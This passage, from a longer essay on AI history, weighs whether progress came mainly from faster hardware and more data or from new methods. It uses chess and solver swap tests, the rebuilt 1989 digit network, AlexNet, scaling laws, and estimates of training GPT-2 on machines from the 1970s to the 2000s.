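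Bixby posed the swap test as a choice between solving an integer program with 2015 software on a 1991 machine and solving it with 1991 software on a 2015 machine. The first would be about 400 times faster. He put the software gain over that period at a factor of 1.1 million, which implies that he assumed a hardware gain of roughly 2,800.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that hardware and algorithms together have improved integer programming by a factor of between a thousand and a million since the early 2000s. Solvers have also begun to use graphics processors effectively, which none of the leading ones did in 2020.

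### Chess

Deep Blue's history fits Moravec's view that speed mainly drove progress in chess. The speed of the machines in the line that led to it doubled every year, from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, according to *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror. Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess.

But a later program can do as well with a tiny fraction of that speed. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, tested Stockfish 8, a leading program that does not use a neural network, in 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 200-point lead scores about 76 per cent against the weaker player. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850. The table adds a figure for 1997 from the follow-up post *A closer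 look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

| Machine | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| Desktop of about 2019, roughly 100,000 MIPS | 3,400 |
| 300 MHz Pentium II, 1997 | 3,000 |
| 100 MHz Intel 486, 1994, about 70 MIPS | 2,850 |

With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did. In benchmarks that the author cites, Stockfish examines 20 to 47 positions a second per MIPS, depending on the processor. At 68 MIPS, where it matched Kasparov's rating, it would examine 1,400 to 3,200 positions a second, while Deep Blue examined at least 60,000 times as many.

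The result comes from a simulation, and nobody ran the program on a 486. The author limited how many positions Stockfish could search and converted that limit into MIPS, a conversion he accepted could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction for slower machines. He also let Stockfish use 1 GB of memory, which almost no 486 had. The ratings come mainly from games between programs and may not carry over exactly to games against people. These errors might add up to a few years of hardware progress, but they are far too small to explain a factor of 60,000.

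A more serious problem is that Stockfish contains knowledge that people found by using fast computers. Its developers test each proposed change by having the new version play thousands of games against the old one on volunteers' machines, and they keep the change if the new version wins more often. Many of the numbers Stockfish uses to judge a position come from such tests. A 486 is about 1,500 times slower than the desktop in the table, so a test that takes one desktop a day would have taken a 486 about four years. The 1994 machine could have run Stockfish, but nobody could have developed it on such machines in a reasonable time. Modern programs can also look up the perfect move in any position with seven pieces or fewer, using tables that fill 140 terabytes and add perhaps 50 points.

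Evidence from the opposite test, running an old program on a new machine, is harder to find. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* searched one of the main rating lists and found results for the 1997 program Fritz 5.32 only on old computers. A contributor to the forum thread *The future of computer chess* describes an equivalent test, in which a recent Stockfish, still without a neural network, easily beat the 2005 program Fruit on the same machine, even though Fruit had a thousand times as much time. If that account is right, 15 years of better programming improved play more than a thousandfold gain in speed would have.

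Better software helps less on very slow machines, however. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that the gap between Stockfish and older programs narrowed at the speeds of the 386, which Intel introduced in 1985. A program that can examine only a few positions has little chance to use the chess knowledge built into it.

### How typical these fields are

Katja Grace, then a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied six areas, including Boolean satisfiability (SAT), games, physics simulations and the factoring of large numbers. She found that better algorithms had generally contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from faster machines. SAT programs improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year in recent competitions. The largest number factored grew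 by 5.5 digits a year, but people also used about ten thousand times as much computing, so she could not tell how much of the gain came from algorithms.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) objected that the President's advisers had drawn a broad conclusion from a single example. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers and identified 113 families of algorithms. Each family consists of the methods for solving one problem, and they compared how many steps successive methods in each family need in the worst case.

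This measure depends strongly on the size of the problem. Suppose one method of sorting a list of *n* items takes *n*² steps and a better one takes *n* log₂ *n*. For a thousand items the better method is 100 times faster, and for a million it is 50,000 times faster.

| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
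| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Rates of improvement varied enormously around the median. About half of the families improved little or not at all, in some cases because the first method was already the best possible. Another 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because a method whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of *n* replaced one whose number of steps grows exponentially. No improvement in hardware can match the gain from such a replacement on large problems.

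Sherry and Thompson counted only methods that guarantee an exact answer. AI relies mostly on methods that don't, so little can be inferred about AI directly from their averages. But the averages do show that the advisers' example was exceptional. Most kinds of program improved more slowly than computers, at least on problems of ordinary size.

### From clear scores to general intelligence

All these problems have a known goal. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed solution makes a logical formula true, and the rules of chess determine who has won. Researchers could therefore try thousands of small changes and keep those that helped. As Voss pointed out in 2002, nobody had a comparable score for general intelligence. Grace also warned that progress on well-defined measures tends to exceed the progress people care about. It is easier to make a speech recogniser more accurate on one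 test than to make it work everywhere people might want to use it.

The tasks in her survey that came closest to general intelligence showed some of the least impressive progress. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Grace quotes, gave the example of extracting facts from news stories. In 1979 a single graduate student wrote a program that got about 40 per cent of the facts right in stories about earthquakes and a few other subjects. Davis thought that the best systems some 35 years later scored in the mid-60s. The tests were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but computers had become millions of times more powerful over that period. He expected further gains to be slow and difficult. Neural networks soon proved him wrong, but he was describing the methods available to the founders of AGI research.

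Swap tests also ignore what it took to find the new method. In one study Bixby describes, researchers ran successive versions of CPLEX on 1,852 integer programs, allowing up to 30,000 seconds for each. Testing a single version could take 21 months of computer time. On machines 2,800 times slower, the factor implied by his swap test, the same work would take almost 5,000 years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that greater computing power made it possible to implement more advanced linear programming algorithms between 1985 and 1995. This supports Moravec's argument that researchers with faster machines would find better methods by experiment.

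Slow computers did not much hold back every kind of method. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34 per cent of the known families of exact algorithms in the 1970s, and a smaller share in each later decade. Slow computers were little obstacle to this work because researchers can prove on paper that an exact algorithm needs fewer steps. Other programs, including most AI programs, improved through experiment, because their designers had to run them to find out how well they worked.

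The swap tests don't show what was possible in the early 1970s, because their oldest machines date from the 1990s. By then a desktop computer was faster than the fastest machine of 1972. Stockfish needed 68 MIPS to reach Kasparov's level, and a PDP-10 in an AI laboratory of 1972 ran at 0.66. Even with enough memory to hold the program, the PDP-10 would have needed about five hours for a move that took the 486 three minutes.

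## Whether old methods worked once they had the resources

If early AI failed for lack of computing power and data, some of its methods should have worked later with more of both. Neural networks are the best test, because most researchers gave up on them twice, around 1970 and again in the 1990s.

Rosenblatt's perceptron had a single layer of adjustable connections. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such a network can't learn certain patterns, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on, however fast the computer. Extra layers remove this limit, but the programmer then needs a way to work out which connections contributed to a mistake. Back-propagation does this. A few people had described it earlier, but according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, it became widely known only through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.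 The perceptron's failure therefore fits the view that AI needed new ideas more than faster computers.

The networks of the late 1980s had back-propagation and still disappointed people, so that failure needs another explanation.

### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network of about 1,000 neurons and 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. It learned by back-propagation from 7,291 small grey images. By 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used a network developed from it.

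Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the network for his 2022 blog post *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop without using the graphics processor, about 3,000 times faster than the original, which took three days on a Sun workstation. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank images from a later collection of digits. He then added newer techniques one after another, and tried more data both with and without them.

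| Version | Training images | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Published result, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Newer ways to measure errors and adjust connections | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| The same, plus copies of each image shifted by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| The same, plus dropout and simpler neurons | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Karpathy's copy with more data and none of the newer techniques | 50,000 | 2.74% |
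| More data and all the newer techniques | 50,000 | 1.25% |

(Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them.)

Newer techniques removed about 60 per cent of the errors, while seven times as much data removed about a third. The techniques also needed more computation. The best version trained on the small set took almost four times as long to train, or nearly 12 days in 1989. The run with more data and no new techniques made 100 passes through 50,000 images. Counting repeats, that was 30 times as many images as the original training run used, and would have taken about three months on the Sun computer used in 1989. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements at this point, and concluded that if he had gone back to 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer.

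Reading digits is an easy task, though, and the 1989 network already did it fairly well. Supporting the resource view requires an example of a method that went from useless to useful once it had more resources.

### A billion words

IBM's speech recogniser is an example of an old method that became practical on faster computers. In the 1970s a group under Fred Jelinek stopped trying to write down the rules of language and used statistics on which words tend to follow which. This takes a lot of text, and IBM had 100 million machine-readable words of legal documents, which it had prepared while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. A machine 10,000 times faster would cut eight hours of processing to about three seconds. By the end of the 1990s people were dictating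 to programs of the same basic kind on home computers.

Banko and Brill worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. Before developing new methods, they tested how much existing programs would improve if the only change was far more text (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001).

Banko and Brill trained four learning programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". One was a perceptron, and another used only the word before and the word after. For training, they collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and other prose, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They trained the programs on growing portions of this text and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

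All four methods were still improving at a billion words, and accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, chose correctly between "among" and "between" 82 per cent of the time after a million words and 90 per cent after a billion. Combining several programs by vote, a popular refinement, improved accuracy when text was scarce but slightly reduced it on the largest sets. Banko and Brill suggested that their field should put less effort into comparing methods on small collections of text and more into building large ones.

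"Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation" acknowledges that its task, choosing between commonly confused words such as "then" and "than", was a lucky one. Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label anything. When the programs were given a million labelled words and had to label the rest themselves, accuracy rose for a while and then fell. But predicting the next word of any text, a much more ambitious task, doesn't require people to label anything either, and language models learn mainly from it.

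### AlexNet

By 2008 many researchers had left neural networks for methods with more elegant mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Meanwhile, a team at Princeton under Fei-Fei Li was building ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images from the web in nearly 22,000 categories. Most earlier collections had held tens of thousands of images. ImageNet's images didn't come with correct labels, so the team hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to label them.

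An annual contest used 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network that won that year, now known as AlexNet. Each program could guess five categories per image. AlexNet's guesses missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of images, and the runner-up's missed it for 26.2 per cent. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network with an error rate of 18.2 per cent would also have won easily.

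AlexNet had eight layers, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. The first five layers were convolutional, like those in LeCun's network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner will detect it anywhere. The last three layers combined the results into a probability for each category. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors made for video games. Neither had enough memory for the whole network, so half of it ran on each.

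The network had about 6,000 times as many parameters as LeCun's and learned from roughly 100,000 times as much picture data. It also had some new parts. Its neurons output zero for negative inputs and passed on positive inputs unchanged, which made a small test network train six times faster than it did with the older, curved response. Dropout and altered copies of the images kept the network from memorising its examples.

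Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton later wrote that deep networks had fallen short in the 1980s because they needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Hinton had reason to favour this explanation, since he had worked on neural networks throughout those years. But Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher who had doubted that neural networks would ever compete, gives nearly the same account in Communications of the ACM. He says the main features of the design hadn't changed since the 1980s, and gives much of the credit for its later success to large labelled datasets and graphics processors.

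### Scaling laws

After 2012, researchers began to measure how much a network gains from more resources. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that errors fall along regular curves as the training data grows. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found similar curves for data, model size and computation, with no sign of levelling off.

The best-known formula is from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", a DeepMind paper:

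L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model that gives the correct token a probability *p* has a loss of −ln *p* on it, and *L* is the average. No model can remove the 1.69, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little text.

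DeepMind fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs, most of them small, and used it to reassess Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for slightly more computation DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99 for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 for the smaller model. DeepMind built the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test, including by more than seven percentage points on a large set of exam questions. Little in the earlier history of AI had allowed researchers to predict the result of an experiment on that scale.

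The gains from added computation are large at first and then small. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the rule for combining the two exponents when people divide computation sensibly between model size and training text: 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. With that exponent, ten times the computation removes 30 per cent of the avoidable loss, and halving the loss takes about ninety times as much computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues from such figures that companies able to buy far more computation than everyone else will eventually get little advantage from it.

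Small gains in prediction can still produce large gains in what a model can do. If a task takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes 12 per cent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 82 per cent.

Text for training language models may also run out, and it may become scarcer than computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* predicted that its trends would break down at some much larger scale, because the amount of training text was growing too slowly to support the predicted improvement. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a formula for a fixed stock of text, in which the best model size stops growing no matter how much computation is available.

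### How much computation, and what it can do

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that the computation used to train notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For the largest language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Chips improved far more slowly, with performance per dollar rising 49 per cent a year since 2023. Most of the growth came from spending, as the cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year.

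| Network | Parameters | Training examples | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 images | 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million images | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The first three figures for computation are rough calculations from each network's size and the length of its training. The last is Epoch AI's estimate for a model from xAI. Training computation grew about seven-million-fold in the 23 years from the digit reader to AlexNet, and a billionfold in the next 13.

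METR (November 2026), in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The tasks are mostly in software. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic (November 2026), in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", reports that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines. The best score when the test came out in early 2025 was 8 per cent.

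Controlling a body is harder. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", Artificial Analysis (November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. OpenAI had not built it specifically to control robots, so even this result is evidence of generality.

### The methods that did not revive

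Faster machines were available to everyone, so symbolic AI should also have revived if resources were all it lacked.

Cyc got much of what its designers had asked for. According to Wang, they expected to encode at least a million facts. By 2017 Cyc contained 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, and four years later IEEE Spectrum judged it nowhere near general intelligence. Someone who holds the resource view can reply that Cyc was still too small, since its rules come to about 2.5 gigabytes at 100 bytes each and Moravec had called for terabytes. But the fault was in the method, because people had to enter Cyc's knowledge by hand and faster computers could not speed that up.

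Hand-written grammars had the same trouble. Linguists often compared "Time flies like an arrow" with "Fruit flies like a banana", because a program can't parse both correctly without the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Researchers tried for decades to write down background knowledge of this kind. By about 1992, programs that learned from large collections of text had displaced hand-written rules in most language research.

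Expert systems survived under other names. Companies in the 1990s called them "business logic", and they also became central to network security. They work well where people have already made the rules, as in tax or insurance, but automating those rules does not bring AGI any closer.

Logical reasoning returned as a tool, in SAT solvers and in proof checkers, which test every step of a mathematical proof. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that no method can solve a standard form of SAT in less than exponential time. Lance Fortnow notes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, one such checker. So a neural network found the argument and symbolic software verified it. The old plan of deriving everyday common sense from axioms did not return. A lack of suitable hardware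 is unlikely to be the reason, since Japan's Fifth Generation project had built machines especially for logic.

Search did revive, but in most cases only after learning had made it more selective. Chess was the exception, since Deep Blue won mainly by examining a great many positions. Go allows around 250 moves at a typical turn, and faster computers never made exhaustive search work there. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to suggest a few promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and searched only the lines these networks rated highly. Such networks replace heuristics that programmers once had to write. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and beat the chess program Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second.

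Since September 2024, companies have trained language models called "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length in words before answering, dropping approaches that fail. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of abilities has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't do this. Newell and Simon wanted much the same from their General Problem Solver, but a programmer had to set up each problem for it.

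### New ideas, or old ones completed

Neural networks changed between 1989 and 2026, which could mean that the old approach was either wrong or unfinished. One way to decide is to ask, for each change, whether more computation and data could have produced the same improvement without it.

For the simpler neurons in AlexNet they could have. Anyone willing to train several times longer could have kept the old ones.

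Initialisation, the choice of starting values for the connections, was a real but small gap in knowledge, and the remedy takes almost no computing. If the starting values are so small that the error signal halves at each layer on its way back through the network, after 20 layers it is about a millionth of its original strength and the earliest layers hardly learn. According to Communications of the ACM, Hinton listed the lack of a good way to set these values among the reasons the networks of the 1980s fell short, along with slow computers and scarce labels. In the mid-2000s he and others got round the problem by first training each layer on unlabelled data, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Deep Learning* (2020), dates to his own work of 1991. AlexNet later managed without this step, starting from small random numbers.

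Attention is the strongest candidate for a new idea. Older language networks processed a sentence one word at a time and stored everything they had read in a memory of fixed size. Attention, which researchers developed for machine translation around 2014, gives the network direct access to earlier words. For each word, it calculates how relevant every earlier word is, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the earlier words' numerical representations. In "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it". In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout and can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors. More resources would not have fully made up for the lack of attention. *Scaling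 Laws for Neural Language Models* compared transformers with an older design of similar size and found the older one as good on the first words of a passage but worse on later ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines old methods. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second network rates highly. Learning from rewards goes back at least to Samuel's checkers program. But the combination could improve a model more than a large increase in size. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

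Later work completed the early neural network methods more than it corrected them. Today's models still consist of layers of simple units that learn by back-propagation, and the additions mostly removed obstacles that would have wasted extra computation. But researchers had to invent those additions, and a 1989 network enlarged a billion times without them would not be a modern language model.

### The bitter lesson and the replies to it

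In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding into programs. He argued that this always helped at first, but that simpler methods that could use more computation then overtook it. Search and learning, he wrote, are the two methods that seem able to improve without limit as computation grows.

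Sutton's rule fills a gap in Moravec's case, because researchers can use it to choose which methods to retry on faster machines. It also accounts for Cyc, whose progress depended on human labour. But it is about which ideas are good, so it doesn't belong wholly to the resource view. Sutton also partly excuses the people he criticises, since he admits that human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program when computation is fixed. Computation was more or less fixed for a researcher with a 1-MIPS machine and a three-year grant.

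Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, answered within days that people had only moved their ingenuity into designing the network, choosing how to train it and labeling the examples. Convolution itself is built-in knowledge, because its inventors knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. He also complained that people learn from a handful of examples, that a self-driving car's computers use 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20, and that the growth of chip speeds was ending.

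Brooks was right about the role of human ingenuity, and Karpathy's experiment supports him on convolution. Karpathy also tried a tiny transformer on the digits, with about as many parameters as LeCun's network but no built-in convolution, and it performed worse than the convolutional version. With hundreds of millions of images, however, transformers later equalled or beat convolutional networks, as Sutton would have predicted. Built-in knowledge seems to help most when data is scarce. Chip performance per dollar has lately doubled every 1.7 years, not much slower than the 18 months of earlier decades.

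In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, so the winning method is not necessarily the best one. Neural networks need enormous amounts of parallel arithmetic, which ordinary processors did badly, so their progress was delayed until the video game industry produced suitable chips. In her example, a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a system a year later did the same with two cores and four graphics processors. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, likewise writes that the available tools have greatly influenced neural-network research.

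Hooker's argument, like Moravec's, implies that early failures are weaker evidence against a method. It also implies that a method's success is weaker evidence that nothing better exists, because some approach nobody can run efficiently today may be in the position neural networks were in around 1990. Hooker's argument gives less support to symbolic AI, which had its own languages and specialised machines in the 1980s.

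Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, disputes that more training computation reliably gives better models. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach highlights her examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, which beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took about five times the computation. By DeepMind's formula, Falcon should have the lower loss, 1.88 against Llama's 1.95, though the comparison is rough because the two companies used different text. If the smaller model still performed better, then better data or training must have outweighed the difference in computation. That is good evidence that performance depends on more than scale, but it doesn't show that scale has stopped helping, because Llama's makers used the same recipe on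 a larger model and got better results.

### Whether more of the same is enough

Many researchers still think AGI needs new ideas. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and became one of the best-known advocates of scaling, said in 2024 that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery" (quoted in *Is AI progress slowing down?*). He repeated the point in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world, because he considers language models a dead end. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, listed learning after training, long-term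 planning and consistency among the things AI still lacked.

Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models imitate what people have written and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that do learn this way to overtake them. By his own rule, a method that relies on human text builds in human knowledge.

The sceptics have been wrong about the pace. METR's figure rose from an hour to more than a day, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that the existing approach would stall in 2025. But companies also changed how they trained models, mainly by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, so the gains did not come from enlarging the same model alone. Both sides can therefore claim the last two years as support.

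Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Wang objects that many people now treat "AGI" and "language model" as the same thing. Language models suit one meaning of "general", the ability to solve the problems people can solve. His own design, NARS, aims at another, the ability to attempt any problem that can be stated, by learning from experience and working with limited knowledge and time. He also warns that people often credit a system with an ability after seeing it succeed only in particular cases. An AGI has to learn as well as solve problems, and current models are better at solving problems than at learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and it keeps new knowledge mainly in notes or in its input text.

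Nobody has run NARS or OpenCog with anything like 10²⁶ FLOP, so comparing them with neural networks is not quite fair. But the budgets for neural networks grew gradually. Each tenfold increase in computation improved the networks, which persuaded someone else to pay for the next increase. OpenCog's backers had no such reason to continue.

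## Whether today's methods could have worked on the old machines

Until a broadly capable program existed, nobody could test McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. Language models now allow a partial test, as Stockfish did for chess. The result depends on whether the old machine only has to run a finished model or also has to train it.

### Running a finished model

In December 2024 the start-up EXO Labs showed small language models running on a Windows 98 computer, TechSpot reported. The company's *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes the machine, a Pentium II with 128 MB of memory bought on eBay for £118.88. The team adapted a 700-line program by Karpathy and compiled it with 26-year-old software.

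| Model | Parameters | Tokens a second | Time for a 100-word paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| stories260K | 260,000 | 39.31 | 3 seconds |
| stories15M | 15 million | 1.03 | 2 minutes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimated) | 4 hours |

The last row is an estimate because the model did not fit in memory. EXO Labs timed a piece of it and allowed for reading the rest from disk.

The two smaller models write only simple children's stories. On the forum Hacker News, adwn quoted a sample from a model of about the smallest size: "I lost my broken broke in my cold rock. It is okay, you can't." Another commenter replied that the program did work, and that such models could have done narrow jobs decades earlier. That may be right, but it is a claim about narrow AI. At one byte per parameter, the smallest model takes up about a quarter as much space as a plain-text book, so it has no room for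 chemistry, law or the other knowledge a general system would need.

Llama 3.2 1B, made by Meta, is a better test. It can summarise a page and follow simple instructions on many subjects, though it reasons poorly. It needs about 2 billion FLOP per token. A Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1976, had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s and could have done that arithmetic in 12 seconds. But its 8 MB of memory would have held less than a hundredth of the model, and reading the rest from disk for every token would have taken much longer. A PDP-10 would have needed 50 minutes per token even if each instruction did one FLOP. So the claim barely holds for a modest model on the best machine of the time, if the user was willing to wait a long time for each token.

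Small models are also getting better. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods make it about three times cheaper each year to run a model of a given ability. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes attributes most of this to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, which has to be trained first. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the training of any larger models.

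### Training one

A hobbyist, dbrll, has trained a transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a DEC minicomputer from the 1970s. *ATTN/11* describes the network, which has 1,216 parameters and learned to reverse a row of eight digits. Hackaday covered the project in March 2026 in *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology*. Training took five and a half minutes, and the program used 19 KB of memory. A first version, in Fortran, would have needed about six and a half hours. Most of the saving came from setting a separate learning rate for each layer, working in whole numbers instead of decimals, and looking up exponentials in a table. A programmer in the 1970s could have done all this, but dbrll already knew that the network could learn the task, and worked out the arithmetic on a modern computer first.

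An earlier program, Xortran, is stronger evidence for the ideas view. It uses back-propagation to learn the two-switch pattern that Rosenblatt's perceptron could not learn, and it runs on an IBM 1130 from 1965 and a PDP-11/20 from 1970. Researchers who gave up on perceptrons around 1970 therefore had machines that could run back-propagation on that small problem, but they lacked the method.

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early example of a useful language model, in 2019. It has 1.5 billion parameters and was among the first programs to write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used to train the model. The blogger dynomight collected four estimates, ranging from 2 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settled on 10²¹. According to Epoch AI figures in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the training text came to about 8 billion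 words, or 10.7 billion tokens, and the model probably read it 10 to 20 times. The usual formula, 6 FLOP per parameter per token, then gives a similar total of 1 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

OpenAI also made a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced it in 90 minutes for $20, using 10 billion tokens (Willison, 2024). The formula gives 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for this run. The eight chips he used could have done at most 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, so the figure is plausible.

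| Fastest machine of its day | Peak speed, FLOP/s | GPT-2 | Smallest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1, 1976 | 160 million | 200,000 years | 1,500 years |
| Cray-2, 1985 | 1.95 billion | 16,000 years | 120 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.83 trillion | 17 years | 47 days |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | 41 trillion | 9 months | 2 days |

These times are too short, because no machine sustains its peak speed. GPT-2 would have taken 24 years to train at the 1.34 trillion FLOP/s that ASCI Red reached on the Linpack test, and language models use hardware less efficiently than Linpack does. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* assumes that a supercomputer of 2012 would have achieved a quarter of its peak, which would make every time in the table four times as long. The Earth Simulator would then have needed about three years to train GPT-2 and eight days to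 train the smallest version.

Corrections of this size hardly matter for the machines of 1976 and 1985. Even people who knew exactly how to build GPT-2 could not have trained it on them, and a PDP-10 would have taken at least 48 million years. By 1997, the world's fastest computer could have trained the smallest GPT-2 in a few months at most. OpenAI did so 22 years later, and hardware speed alone cannot explain that delay.

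But most researchers had nothing like ASCI Red. The smallest GPT-2 would have taken about 110 years to train on a $1,000 PC of 2002, like the one Voss thought adequate for a prototype AGI.

### Memory and text

Training a model takes more memory than running it. The usual method stores four numbers for each parameter: its value, the direction in which to change it, and two running averages that set the size of the change. At four bytes a number, training GPT-2 takes 24 GB and training its smallest version takes 2 GB, before counting intermediate results. The Cray-1 had room for about half a million parameters. The smallest GPT-2 would have filled a Cray-2's memory. ASCI Red had nearly 600 GB, but it was split into thousands of separate pieces, so programmers would have had to divide the model among them.

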